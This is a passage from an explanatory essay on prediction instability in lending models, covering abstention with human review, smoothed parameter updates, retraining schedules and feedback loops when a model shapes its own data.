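A lender can also let the model decide only when its refits agree. In the earlier case, each applicant's score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across refits, and the flip rate was 5.6 percent. If the lender sends every applicant for whom fewer than 90 percent of refits agree to a loan officer, the officers will receive about 13 percent of applicants, and the flip rate for the rest will be about 1 percent.

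The lender has to pay for the extra reviews, and the officers' decisions on borderline files may be no more consistent than the model's. People who are rare in the data may also wait longer for a decision, because predictions for them tend to vary more between refits. Abstaining does not help when all the refits make the same mistake. With the heavy penalty, they would all give a figure of about 78 percent for the farming district, so none of its applicants would be sent to a loan officer.

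### When a model should change

Any remedy that ties a model to its past makes it slower to respond to real change. Suppose a lender sets each new parameter to 80 percent of the old value plus 20 percent of the value from fresh data. Over many updates, this cuts the standard deviation due to sampling to a third of what fresh data alone would give. But if a recession changes the true value, 80 percent of the resulting error remains after the first update and about half after the third. If the lender updates every six months, correcting half of the error takes about a year and a half.

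The tolerance in Bertsimas and colleagues' retraining method is safer in this respect, because it excludes an old model that fits the current data much worse than the best candidate. However, each update trains on all the data collected so far. By the tenth update, the newest batch makes up only about a tenth of the data, so a recent change may hardly affect which model fits best.

Not every change in the data requires a new model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives an example in which the data drift across the old model's decision boundary. Updating is worthwhile there if users ask about cases near the boundary, but not if they ask about cases far from it, which the old model still gets right. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds the cost of prediction errors to the cost of each retraining and looks for the schedule with the lowest total.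 A lender could include the harm from reversed decisions in the cost of retraining. It would then accept some instability when a new model prevents enough errors, and keep the old one when retraining would probably only change which borderline applicants are refused.

Sometimes the old model has shaped the new data, as when a shop's recommendations affect what its customers buy. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what the model predicts, such as a product's quality, doesn't depend on the model. Hardt proves that repeated retraining with suitable regularisation then converges to the direction of that part, even if the model's own influence is much larger. A shop that kept its first model for the sake of stability would not reach that direction.
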